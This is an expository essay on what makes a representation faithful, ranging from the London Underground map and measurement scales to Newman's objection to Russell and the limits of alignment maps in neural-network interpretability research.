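# Faithfulness of representations: what a representation keeps, loses and adds relative to its object

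## What a representation is and what it means for one to be faithful

A representation is something that stands for another thing, its object, and that people can use to learn about that object. Maps, portraits, X-ray pictures and scientific models are representations, and many researchers also count perceptions and some internal states of computers. Every useful representation keeps some features of its object, drops others, and has features of its own that come from the way it is made. Roughly, a representation is faithful to the extent that someone who relies on it will get things right about its object.

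The map of the London Underground keeps some features of the network, loses others and adds some of its own. Harry Beck sketched it in 1931, and the Underground adopted it two years later. Beck drew the lines only horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, enlarged the crowded centre, and left out everything above ground except the Thames. The map keeps the order of the stations on each line and the places where a passenger can change trains. It loses distances and much of the information about direction. For example, Notting Hill Gate is south of Paddington, but the map shows it to the west. The map also adds straight lines and even spacing between stations, which have no counterpart in the tunnels.

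*Mind the Map!* (Guo 2010) examines whether passengers take the drawn distances for real ones by studying the routes they choose. Many pairs of stations have more than one sensible route between them, and the one that looks shorter on paper may be slower by train. Guo used 18,894 trips from a passenger survey that ran from 1998 to 2005 and worked out which other routes each passenger could have taken. Guo then recorded each route's length on the printed map and its travel time according to the transport authority's own network model. A statistical model used these and other attributes, such as waiting and walking times, to estimate the chance that a passenger would pick each route.

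A route was 0.416 per cent less likely to attract a passenger if it was 10 per cent longer on the map, and 0.194 per cent less likely if it took 10 per cent more travel time. Map length therefore had 2.14 times the influence of travel time, and 1.69 times among people who rode at least five days a week. Guo concludes that passengers trust the map more than their own experience. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small effects. Nobody redrew the map to see whether choices changed, and the travel times came from a model, so they may differ from what passengers had experienced. Still, map length helped predict choices even after accounting for travel time, including among the frequent riders, who had had many chances to learn how long the routes really took.

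The symbols for interchanges also seem to affect where people change trains. Victoria and Oxford Circus are crowded and awkward places to change, but the map shows each as a simple dot. Guo estimates that the dots attract nearly 1,500 extra changing passengers to the two stations on a weekday, a little under 1% of those who change there. At Baker Street, which the map shows as separate symbols joined by a link, Guo estimates that 216 people stay away.

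Some evidence suggests that the drawing also shapes how residents picture their city. *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?* describes a study in which inhabitants of Greater Paris, London and Berlin drew sketch maps of their regions. The sketches correlated better with the transit map than with the geographical one. The same paper suggests that Guo's result may be limited in practice, because prior knowledge of a city may interact with the drawing's visual influence.

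### Object, vehicle, medium, key and user

A few terms help explain what went wrong for these passengers. The *object* is what a representation is about, here the railway. The *vehicle* is the thing that does the representing, here a sheet of paper with coloured ink on it. The *medium* is the vehicle's kind of material and format, including their constraints. For example, paper is flat, and no flat map of the Earth can keep all distances in proportion.

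The *key* is the rule that pairs features of the vehicle with features of the object, such as a colour with the Central line or a symbol with an interchange. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a set of pipes and tanks that models an economy, in which a litre of water stands for a certain sum of money. Without this rule, the machine would not represent an economy. The *user* reads the vehicle by the key, for some purpose. The philosopher Ronald Giere included users and purposes in his definition of representation, in which somebody uses a model to represent a part of the world for a purpose.

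These terms let us separate three complaints about representations that people often confuse. One is omission. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, Newton's theory of gravity represents the changing positions and velocities of the planets but leaves out changes in their colour. This omission misleads nobody, because astronomers interested in colour know they have to look elsewhere.

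Falsehood is worse. If a map showed an interchange where two lines cross without a passage between them, a passenger who read it correctly would get off the train and find no way to reach the other line.

An *artefact* is a feature of the vehicle that comes from the medium and matches nothing in the object, such as the straightness of the Central line on the Underground map. The straightness is not false, because the key gives it no meaning, and a passenger who knows the key will ignore it. But nothing on the map marks which features count. Guo's passengers behaved as if they were using a different key, in which a longer line means a longer trip. The map is already correct by the official key, so either passengers must learn to read it differently or somebody must change the design. Guo suggests the Underground could redraw some links and interchanges to steer people away from crowded platforms.

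### Representing a thing, and representing it as something

None of this explains what makes the sheet of paper about the Underground. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* that likeness is not enough to make one thing represent another. Likeness runs in both directions. If a painting is like the Duke of Wellington, then the Duke is like the painting, but he does not represent it. Everything is also like itself, but very few things represent themselves. Hilary Putnam later imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and does not intend to draw him. In Putnam's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, the trail by itself is not a picture of anyone.

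The philosopher Paul Crowther replies that Goodman's arguments don't refute the view that pictures need likeness. Even if they show that likeness is not enough, a defender of likeness can say that a picture needs it along with something else. Goodman rejects this weaker claim too. As *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on his book, puts it, "almost anything may stand for almost anything else." Crowther may be right about pictures, but Goodman's view looks stronger for representation in general, since the word "Churchill" looks nothing like the man.

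Goodman's own answer is denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer. What a vehicle denotes is separate from what kind of thing it shows. A cartoon of Churchill as a bulldog denotes Churchill but is a bulldog-picture. A painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture that denotes nothing, because there are no unicorns. So one can ask what any representation is *of* and what it represents that thing *as*.

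A bad portrait is still a portrait of its sitter, because the painter and the people who commission the work decide whom it denotes. If the painter gives him the wrong nose, the result is a picture of that man with a nose he does not have. If likeness decided whom a portrait denotes, a sufficiently bad one would be a portrait of somebody else, or of nobody, and could not misrepresent its sitter. A representation can be wrong about its object only if something other than accuracy determines what that object is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore tests any theory of scientific representation by whether it allows for misrepresentation.

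Denotation alone is easy to establish, however. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen observe that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. Their critics answer that nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker. Now suppose that a pepper mill stands for Mozambique and that right on the table means east. If the shaker is to the right of the mill, the arrangement correctly shows that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. It doesn't show how wide the sea between them is, and a guest who measured the gap on the table to find out would be making the Underground passengers' mistake.

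### Hertz's images

In the introduction to *Die Prinzipien der Mechanik* (1910, first published in 1894), the physicist Heinrich Hertz explains what a scientific theory must get right and what it may get wrong without harm. He writes that people form images of external things so that they can foresee events and act in time. He sets one requirement for these images, which is that whatever necessarily follows from the image in thought must itself be an image of what necessarily follows from the thing in nature.

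Modern notation makes the requirement compact. Let *f*(*x*) be the image of a state *x* of the object, let *N* be the change that nature brings about, and let *T* be the step of reasoning that a thinker carries out on the image. Then

*T*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*N*(*x*)).

An astronomer can record where Mars is tonight and calculate where it will be in a month, or she can wait a month and record what she sees. If her theory is a good image, both methods give the same position, and the calculation is useful because it is quicker. In mathematics, a condition of this form defines a homomorphism, a mapping that carries chosen relations over from one structure to another. Hertz thought that images need not agree with things in any other way, and that we cannot find out whether they do.

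Different images of the same object can satisfy the requirement, so Hertz gives three criteria for judging them. An image is *permissible* if it does not contradict the laws of thought. It is *correct* if its essential relations do not contradict the relations of the things themselves, which restates the original requirement. Of two images that are both permissible and correct, the more *appropriate* one captures more of the object's essential relations or, if they capture equally many, is simpler because it has fewer superfluous or "empty" relations. Hertz says that permissibility and correctness both have yes-or-no answers, but the answer on permissibility holds for all time, while later experience may overturn the answer on correctness. Appropriateness has no clear-cut answer, because one image may be better in some respects and its rival in others.

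Nobody can get rid of empty relations entirely, on Hertz's view. The images are the work of a particular kind of mind, and its way of picturing things has to leave some mark on them. Empty relations are artefacts, in other words, and the medium is human thought. Hüttemann, in *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz’s Philosophy of Science*, finds an earlier version of the idea in lectures that Hertz gave at Kiel in 1884. Hertz's example there was the diameter of a gas atom. Physicists used this length to connect a gas's conduction of heat with its internal friction and its refraction of light. Hertz took the connection to be a fact about nature. The small ball with a diameter was something the mind had to add in order to picture anything at all. (Physicists have since imaged single atoms and measured their sizes, so a relation that looks empty at one time may not stay so.)

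Commentators disagree about how much freedom this leaves. McCall, in *The Points of the Picture*, holds that on Hertz's theory even a perfect science could end up with two equally good images of the same facts. Hüttemann argues that Hertz thought the variety of images was temporary and expected evidence and criticism to eliminate all but one, as he believed his own experiments had done in favour of Maxwell's equations. Hertz does write of the most appropriate images emerging from long testing, which favours Hüttemann. But even a single remaining image would contain empty relations, so its users would still need to know which of its features to ignore.

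### Faithful for a question

Hertz was mainly interested in questions about what will happen next. Other users have other questions, and a representation that answers one correctly may not answer another correctly. Faithfulness is always relative to a question. A representation is *faithful for a question* if it gives the right answer when the user reads it by its key. The Underground map is faithful for "where do I change?" but not for "is it quicker to walk?"

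New York found this out with its 1972 subway map, which was also highly schematic. The map showed Central Park, which is long from north to south, as a rectangle that was wider from east to west, and it put one Broadway station on the wrong side of Eighth Avenue. The city dropped the map nine years later because, according to Guo, passengers could not accept so much distortion. Many New York stations are named after numbered streets, and passengers who navigate by street number are likely to ask where a station is in the street grid. Passengers in London have less reason to ask because its medieval streets are a tangle.

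Faithfulness depends on the question and the key, but once these are fixed, facts about the railway determine whether the map's answer is right, whatever the user wishes. Some comparisons also hold for every user. If one map correctly answers every question that another does, and others too, it is more faithful. Most pairs of maps can't be ranked this way. A street plan and the Underground map each answer questions that the other cannot, so which is better depends on what the user needs to know.

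A perfect copy of an object would be accurate in every respect, but it can still be useless as a representation. Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* and, later, Jorge Luis Borges's *On Exactitude in Science* satirise perfect copying by imagining a map as large as the country itself. In both stories the map ends up unused. A traveller who wants to know the distance between two towns on such a map has to walk it, as he would on the ground. A map saves labour by leaving things out, so that whatever the user needs is small enough to take in and easy to find. Being a perfect copy is also not enough to make something a representation, since two identical cars from the same factory do not represent each other.

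An engineer who can't crash a customer's car may crash a duplicate to learn how the customer's car would fare. The duplicate then represents the customer's car, because it has a user with a question in mind and a key for interpreting it, under which some features, such as scratches on the paint, are ignored.

### Neural networks in brief

Mapmakers draw up a map's key in advance, but nobody does this for artificial neural networks, which are also vehicles. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model is a neural network that produces text. It first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer uses the weights to compute a new list for every token from the lists below it, and can also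 use information from other tokens in the text. The lists at the intermediate layers are the network's *hidden states*, often thousands of numbers long for a single token. From the last of them, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts all the weights slightly each time so that the actual next token would have been more probable. No programmer decides what the numbers in a hidden state stand for, so if they stand for anything, researchers have to work out the key afterwards.

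## Structure that carries over from object to representation

A carpenter can find out whether two planks will fit end to end along a wall without carrying them there. She measures them at 120 and 90 centimetres and adds the numbers to get 210. The wall is only 200 centimetres long, so the planks won't fit. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning, which means using a stand-in to reason about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as something that any account of scientific representation must explain.

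The carpenter *encodes* the planks as numbers, reasons with the numbers alone, and *decodes* the result into a prediction about the planks. The method works because the operation on the vehicle, addition, matches the operation on the object, laying planks end to end. Hertz's requirement on images covers the case where the prediction is about a later state of the object. Decoding can be the hardest part. A shipbuilder who tows a scale model through a tank needs a good deal of fluid mechanics to calculate the force on a liner at sea from the force on the model.

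### Isomorphism and homomorphism

In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley quotes Swoyer's definition of a structural representation as one in which the pattern of relations among its parts mirrors the pattern among the parts of its object. Mathematicians can define this mirroring exactly. In the *Introduction* to *Foundations of Measurement*, Krantz, Luce, Suppes and colleagues (1971) begin with a collection of straight rods. We can compare two rods by laying them side by side, aligned at one end, and seeing which sticks out at the other.

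Suppose rod A is shorter than rods B and C, which are equally long. The rods with the relation "longer than" form a *relational structure*, which is a set of things with one or more relations among them. Numbers with the relation "greater than" form another. If we assign 1 to A and 2 to both B and C, one rod is longer than another exactly when its number is greater, so the assignment is a homomorphism.

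An *isomorphism* is a homomorphism that also gives different things different images. The assignment above is not an isomorphism, because B and C share a number. A reader who sees the number 2 can tell how long the rod is but not whether it is B or C. If C were slightly longer than B, assigning the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would give an isomorphism.

Many mathematicians use a looser definition of homomorphism, in which relations must carry over from object to vehicle but not back. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, calls a homomorphism *strong* if relations carry over in both directions. Suppose rods A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and B and C are equally long. The numbers still meet the looser definition, because any rod that is longer than another has the greater number. But a reader would wrongly conclude from 3 being greater than 2 that C is longer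 than B.

A code can be useful without being a homomorphism. Rizza describes a sender who divides a map of the sea into 35 squares and transmits 35 digits, with a 1 for each of the three squares that contain an island and a 0 for the rest. The receiver factors 35 into 5 and 7, draws a grid of five rows and seven columns, and marks the islands. The receiver gets every position right, but the digits are awkward to reason with, whereas a homomorphism lets the user finish the reasoning before decoding anything. For example, if the sender writes out the rows one after another, the seventh and eighth digits are neighbours although their squares are on opposite sides of the map.

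### What numbers add

Not all arithmetic on measurements means something for the things measured, and measurement theory works out which operations do. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides the subject into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers to things at all, and the second is to find out how much choice remains in assigning them.

A *representation theorem* answers the first. It is a proof that, if a collection of things meets certain conditions, there is a homomorphism from it into a particular structure of numbers. For rods that people can compare and lay end to end, the conditions include these:

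- If a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c.
- Adding the same rod to each of two others does not change which is longer.
- Enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will be longer than any given rod.

When the rods meet these and a few further conditions, people can assign them numbers so that longer rods get larger numbers and the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their individual numbers. People do this in practice with a ruler. If 480 one-millimetre rods laid end to end are shorter than a given rod and 481 are longer, that rod is between 480 and 481 millimetres long. Shorter unit rods can make this interval arbitrarily narrow.

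Real comparisons can fail to meet the conditions. If the eye misses small differences, rod b may look as long as c, and c as long as d, while b looks longer than d. Rods that look equal should get equal numbers, so b and d would need the same number, but b would also need a greater number than d because it looks longer. Krantz and colleagues point out that ordering rods by number works only if the comparison is fine enough to detect the differences among them.

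A *uniqueness theorem* answers the second problem by describing all the assignments that work equally well. For length, any two of them differ only by a positive factor, such as the 2.54 that converts inches to centimetres. Narens and Luce (1986) summarise this by saying that the measurement is unique once a unit is chosen. A change from one acceptable assignment to another is a *permissible transformation*, which alters the numbers but not the information about the object.

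The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by their permissible transformations in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives his scheme, in which these are the main types for quantities that come in degrees:

| Scale | Permissible transformations | Examples | What carries over from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | Order |
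| Interval | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in °C or °F | Order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, mass, temperature in kelvins | Order, ratios of differences, and ratios |

Counting permits no transformation except leaving the number unchanged. If there are seven people in a room, no choice of unit makes the number of people fourteen.

### Which numerical claims are about the object

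A numerical claim is about the object only if its truth value stays the same under every permissible transformation. If a change of units can make a true claim false, the claim is at least partly about the units.

20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the ratio of 2 is an artefact of where the Celsius scale has its zero. Converted to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32), the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50.

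Now suppose that Wednesday reaches 30°C. The rise from Monday to Wednesday is twice the rise from Monday to Tuesday, and this claim survives the conversion:

The ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F. The ratio is (30 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 2 in Celsius, and (86 − 50) / (68 − 50) = 36 / 18 = 2 in Fahrenheit.

The same happens with any interval scale, because subtracting removes the added constant and dividing removes the multiplier:

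[(*ax* + *b*) − (*ay* + *b*)] / [(*az* + *b*) − (*ay* + *b*)] = (*x* − *y*) / (*z* − *y*).

Ratios of temperatures do mean something on the Kelvin scale, because its zero is not arbitrary. In kelvins, Tuesday is about 3.5 per cent hotter than Monday. Ratios of weights are meaningful too. Suppes and Zinnes observe that "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning without a named scale, but that a ratio of 1.42 between his weight and Jane Austen's would be the same in pounds or kilograms.

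Comparing averages on an ordinal scale can mislead, because the numbers record only order. The Mohs numbers, for example, record which minerals scratch which. Talc at 1 and corundum at 9 average 5, while apatite at 5 and feldspar at 6 average 5.5, so the second pair seems harder. Squaring all the numbers preserves the minerals' order but changes the averages to 41 and 30.5, which makes the first pair seem harder. The same problem can arise when researchers average survey answers that rate agreement from 1 to 7, because the step from 5 to 6 need not be the same increase in agreement as the step from 6 to 7.

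Passing the test does not make a claim true. "A mouse weighs twice as much as an elephant" is false in every unit.

The test also assumes a type of scale, and that assumption can be disputed. In 1896 the physicist Ernst Mach considered thermometers containing different fluids, which expand at rates that are not proportional to each other as they warm. Two such thermometers could give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water, but only one of them might show a given rise in temperature as exactly twice another. Mach concluded that there is no fact about which intervals are equal until people choose a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that, if this were only a convention, it would be hard to explain why newer instruments improve on older ones and why different methods tend to agree. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit cannot settle the matter, because both scales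 already share a standard for equal intervals.

### Can shared structure explain misrepresentation?

Some philosophers use homomorphism to explain what representation is. Like the view that a portrait denotes the person it resembles, this seems to leave no room for misrepresentation.

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, answers by separating a representation's content from its target. The content is the set of structures that map homomorphically onto the model. Something else, such as a scientist's intention or a causal link, determines the target. If the target is part of the content, the model represents it correctly; otherwise the model misrepresents it. In the portrait with the wrong nose, the content is a man with that nose and the target is the sitter.

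Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, reply that whatever picks the target then determines by itself what the model represents. It can pick a target that fits the model or one that does not, and the model represents the target either way, so homomorphism is not necessary for representation. Homomorphism also cannot settle which of two targets a model represents when both fit equally well. Suppose a hotel has identical floors and a guest takes the plan of the third floor for a plan of the fourth. The guest is mistaken about what the plan represents, but nothing in the plan's structure could reveal the mistake.

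Their other objection concerns inaccurate models. A standard example treats the molecules of a gas as tiny elastic billiard balls in a box. Billiard balls are hard and shiny, and molecules are neither. Pero and Suárez call it *pretence* when a model has properties that its target lacks, and *abstraction* when the target has properties that the model lacks. For example, a gas expands irreversibly into empty space, and nothing in the collisions of the balls corresponds to this. A model *simulates* when it does both for the same parts of the target. Their example is viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. The physicist Norman Campbell noted that in the model a gas's viscosity depends on the size and shape of its container, while in experiments on a given gas it depends only on density and temperature.

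Bartels's definition requires relations to carry over in both directions, but abstraction violates the requirement from gas to model, and pretence violates the one from model to gas. Bartels therefore loosens both requirements for representations that work imperfectly. According to Pero and Suárez, loosening the requirement from model to gas allows some pretence, when several parts of the target share one image. But they argue that loosening the requirement from gas to model removes it entirely, since a model could then drop any or all relations. Bartels grants that in the extreme case no content would be left.

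This second objection proves less than it seems to. Pero and Suárez define abstraction so that a relation holds in the target and its counterpart fails in the model. This definition treats an omission as a falsehood. A street map without contour lines does not represent the area as flat, and a defender of homomorphism can leave height off the list of relations that the map has to preserve. Pero and Suárez object to a similar move, reducing the billiard balls to the properties they share with molecules, because it requires knowing in advance which properties are shared. But users often choose the relations before they know whether these match. The carpenter decides to record length and ignore colour before she has measured anything. Viscosity is a better case for Pero and Suárez, because physicists wanted to predict it and the model's prediction was wrong.

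Pero and Suárez's first objection is the stronger one, and it leaves Bartels with a choice. If the homomorphism has to hold between a model and its actual target, inaccurate models do not represent. If it has to hold only between the model and the things it would fit, a model can represent its target without being homomorphic to it. Bartels does show that homomorphism can define what a model would have to match to be right, and that this is compatible with error. Pero and Suárez show that homomorphism does not determine which thing a model is about, but they accept that it can help to assess a model's accuracy, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a more recent defence, *The structural view of representation*, Ghins claims only that a transfer of structure is necessary for a representation to succeed, and he includes a user and a context in his account of representing.

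### Maley on which relations count

Someone has to describe a gas as a set with relations before a homomorphism can be defined on it, and there are many ways to do so. This makes homomorphisms easy to find, which was the core of the mathematician Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928.

Maley uses a thermometer to show how easy it is to construct a homomorphism. In his example, a column of liquid stands at 12 centimetres for 0°C, 44 for 1°C and 5 for 2°C. If we define a relation among heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 comes before 5, the order of the heights mirrors the order of the temperatures, so the assignment is a homomorphism. But nobody would call the device a good thermometer, and Maley denies that it is a structural representation at all. He requires the mapping to preserve the order that magnitudes already have, so that a higher temperature never goes with a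 shorter column. Suppes and Zinnes similarly ask for a simple and familiar numerical relation, because some numerical relation will always match a finite collection of things.

The requirement leads to Maley's main thesis, that structural representation and analog representation are the same. In an analog representation, some magnitude of the vehicle increases or decreases with the magnitude it represents. The change need not be smooth. If a thermometer's liquid can rise only in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100, it has 101 possible heights for a far greater number of temperatures. Many temperatures then share a height, so the mapping can be a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. The smallest difference the thermometer can show is its *resolution*.

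Maley extends this account of analog representation to more dimensions. In a black-and-white photograph, positions on the paper preserve positions in the scene, and the grey level at each point preserves the order of light intensities. A plan of a shopping centre preserves only the positions. A digital thermometer is not analog, because the pattern of segments that forms "15" is not greater than the pattern that forms "14".

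Yet a reader who knows how numerals work can reason from a digital display, because the number 15 is greater than 14 even if the shapes on the screen are not. With the column of liquid, the order is in the vehicle itself, so a child who can't read numbers can see which of two days was warmer. This distinction is useful, but it makes Maley's kind of structural representation narrower than the kind Suppes and Krantz describe.

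Other philosophers doubt that structural representations form a single kind. Facchin traces much of the confusion in the debate to the term "structural representation". According to Maley, Facchin takes the term to cover at least four different types. Artiga (2026) questions whether using a structural correspondence makes a mechanism a distinctive kind of representation, distinct from a mere detector. Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, so the argument between Bartels and his critics does not affect Maley's thesis.

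Beck's London Underground map is a harder case for Maley. He can account for the order of stations along a line, since positions along the drawn line increase with positions along the real one. But passengers also use the map to find where two lines connect, and a connection is either there or not. For simple plans, Maley says that the distances and directions between the markers carry the structure. Beck's map distorts both, yet passengers can still use it to find where to change trains.

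## Why shared structure is not enough

Maley's scrambled thermometer counted as a homomorphism because he could choose which relation among the heights mattered. Anyone who can choose both the relation and the key can make nearly any vehicle agree with nearly any object, so such agreement is not evidence that the vehicle represents the object.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. For example, a person who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the events causing them form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but she can't tell what that respect is. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compares this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

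Newman's example of shared structure is a drawing of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. Suppose the group is Ann, Bob and Carol, and the drawing is a chain of three dots. Each of the three pairs may or may not be acquainted, which allows eight patterns. Three of these are chains, each with a different person in the middle. Learning that acquaintance forms a chain among these people therefore rules out the other five.

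Now leave out the word "acquaintance" and claim only that *some* relation forms a chain among them. Newman's argument shows that this is true whatever the three people are like:

1. In Russell's logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, even if the pairs have nothing in common.
2. "Ann with Bob, and Bob with Carol" is a set of pairs, so it is a relation, even if the three have never met.
3. This relation forms a chain.
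4. So some relation forms a chain among Ann, Bob and Carol.

The claim rules out none of the eight patterns. It would be just as true of a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon. The argument also works for larger collections and more complicated structures, as long as the number of things matches the number of places.

Russell's claim about the notes is of this weak kind, because he says we know nothing about in what respect the events form a series. Any three events form a series in some respect, if merely listing them counts as ordering them. Newman concludes that, on Russell's theory, we could discover only how many things the unperceived world contains.

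Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own statements were "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that Russell still had an answer. Russell's theory assumed infinitely many events, and an infinite number of things does not settle their order. The whole numbers, for example, can run 1, 2, 3 and so on, or all the odd ones can come before all the even ones. But this seems to help Newman, because if the same things can stand in either order, it is trivially true that some relation puts them in the first order and another puts them in the second.

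Later defenders of structural knowledge have a better reply. They leave only some of the relations open, keeping a theory's words for observable things and replacing its theoretical terms with "some *x*". Nespica (2014), in *On the Unity and Continuity of Science*, does this for alpha particles: there is some *x* that consists of a pair of *y*s and a pair of *z*s, and a sheet of paper can usually stop it. "Sheet of paper" keeps its ordinary meaning, so an experiment could show that the sentence is false. The blog post *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) therefore calls it a confusion to think that such a sentence states only how many things there are. Beyond its observable consequences, however, the sentence still adds only a condition on how many things there are. Newman's objection therefore still applies to the unobservable part of the theory, which is the part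 Russell cared about.

### Likeness and computation

Likeness runs in both directions, as Goodman pointed out, so it can't settle which of two things represents the other. Likeness is also too common. Chakravartty (2009) notes in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* that any two things are alike in endlessly many respects, such as existing after the Big Bang. Saying only that a picture resembles its subject is as uninformative as saying only that some relation forms a chain. Chakravartty adds that most philosophers who appeal to similarity also rely on users' intentions to pick out the similarities that matter.

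Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computation in 1988. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. A simple traffic light is one, since it goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A boulder warming in the sun for six seconds is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we call its states in the first and fourth seconds "green", those in the second and fifth "amber", and those in the third and sixth "red", then under these labels the boulder has run the traffic light's program twice.

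Putnam concluded that every physical system is a model of every finite automaton. Isaac (2019) argues in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that the consequence for psychology is that a computational description can't single out the processes that make up thinking if it fits everything.

The boulder's key covers only what actually happened. Pressing a traffic light's pedestrian button changes what the light does next, but the key doesn't specify what would count as pressing a button on the boulder. So to test whether a system really runs a program, it seems we should interfere with it and see whether it reacts as the program would. Researchers can do this with neural networks, but a sufficiently flexible key can pass this test too.

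### Matching any algorithm to a neural network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one of their tasks, the network must finish a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task first works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

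To test whether a network does the same, researchers look for an *alignment map*, which rewrites a hidden state as a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for the algorithm's intermediate result. The researchers copy those numbers from the rewritten hidden state for a sentence in which the first-named person is the giver into the one for the mango sentence. They then convert the edited list back into a hidden state and let the network finish. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

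Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

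Given these, *any* algorithm that solves the task matches the network, including algorithms that reach the same answers by quite different steps.

The proof uses a trick much like Newman's list. Each hidden state identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can pack all the information about the input into every number on the new list. The algorithm's intermediate result can then be worked out from whichever number is supposed to represent it. Swapping numbers creates combinations that no input would produce. The map converts each of these into an unused hidden state that happens to make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused states because there are uncountably many possible hidden states but only countably many inputs.

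A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained maps of different complexity for language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the larger models learned to finish sentences like the one about the mango, but the most flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. These maps even scored 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover those untrained models, since they don't solve the task, so the experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the cases in the proof.

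In a second task, a small network was given two pairs of inputs and had to detect when the inputs were equal within both pairs or within neither. The best map scored over 80 per cent when the network's weights were random. The exception was an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, which scored around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

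If an untrained network appears to follow an algorithm perfectly, the match must come from the map between them. A natural response is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the hidden state, scored close to perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training.

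That is a reason to trust linear maps more, but there is evidence that networks store some information in ways that a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma: a simple map may miss information that the network stores, while a powerful one may find information that the network doesn't. They know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They lean towards linear maps in this case but say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

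### Natural relations and simple keys

Newman expected somebody to object that a list such as "Ann with Bob, and Bob with Carol" is not a real relation. Isaac's answer, which resembles Maley's, is that a match counts only if we fixed the relations before looking for it. For example, there is another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3. One could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but no mathematician would accept this as proof that the usual orders match.

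This excludes arbitrary lists, but it doesn't save Russell's view. To know that a relation is real or physical is to know something about it besides its structure, and he had denied that we know any such thing. It also leaves too many matches. Three rods might come in the same order by length, weight and temperature, and all these orders are natural. Nespica describes a similar worry about whole theories, that the mathematics of colliding bodies might match the mathematics of economic exchange.

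Restricting the key looks more promising, because trivial matches tend to need very long keys. The boulder's key has a separate entry for every second, and the alignment map in the proof may need one for every input. Anyone who writes out such a key has to work out all the answers herself, and then she has no use for the vehicle. A good key should therefore give right answers in cases that nobody consulted when making it.

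Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, and it scored badly. Unlike insisting on linear maps, this kind of test doesn't require researchers to decide in advance how a network stores information. But the new cases have to be different enough, since the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

Requiring simplicity does not help with the case of Ann, Bob and Carol, because a list of two pairs is as simple as any rule. Simplicity also depends on the reader. Goodman imagined a realistic painting and a second one with the perspective reversed and every colour replaced by its complement. He thought the two equally faithful, since a viewer who knew the system could get the same information from either. The first seems more realistic only because of "how easily [the information] issues", which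 depends on what viewers are used to.

### Causal links and exploited matches

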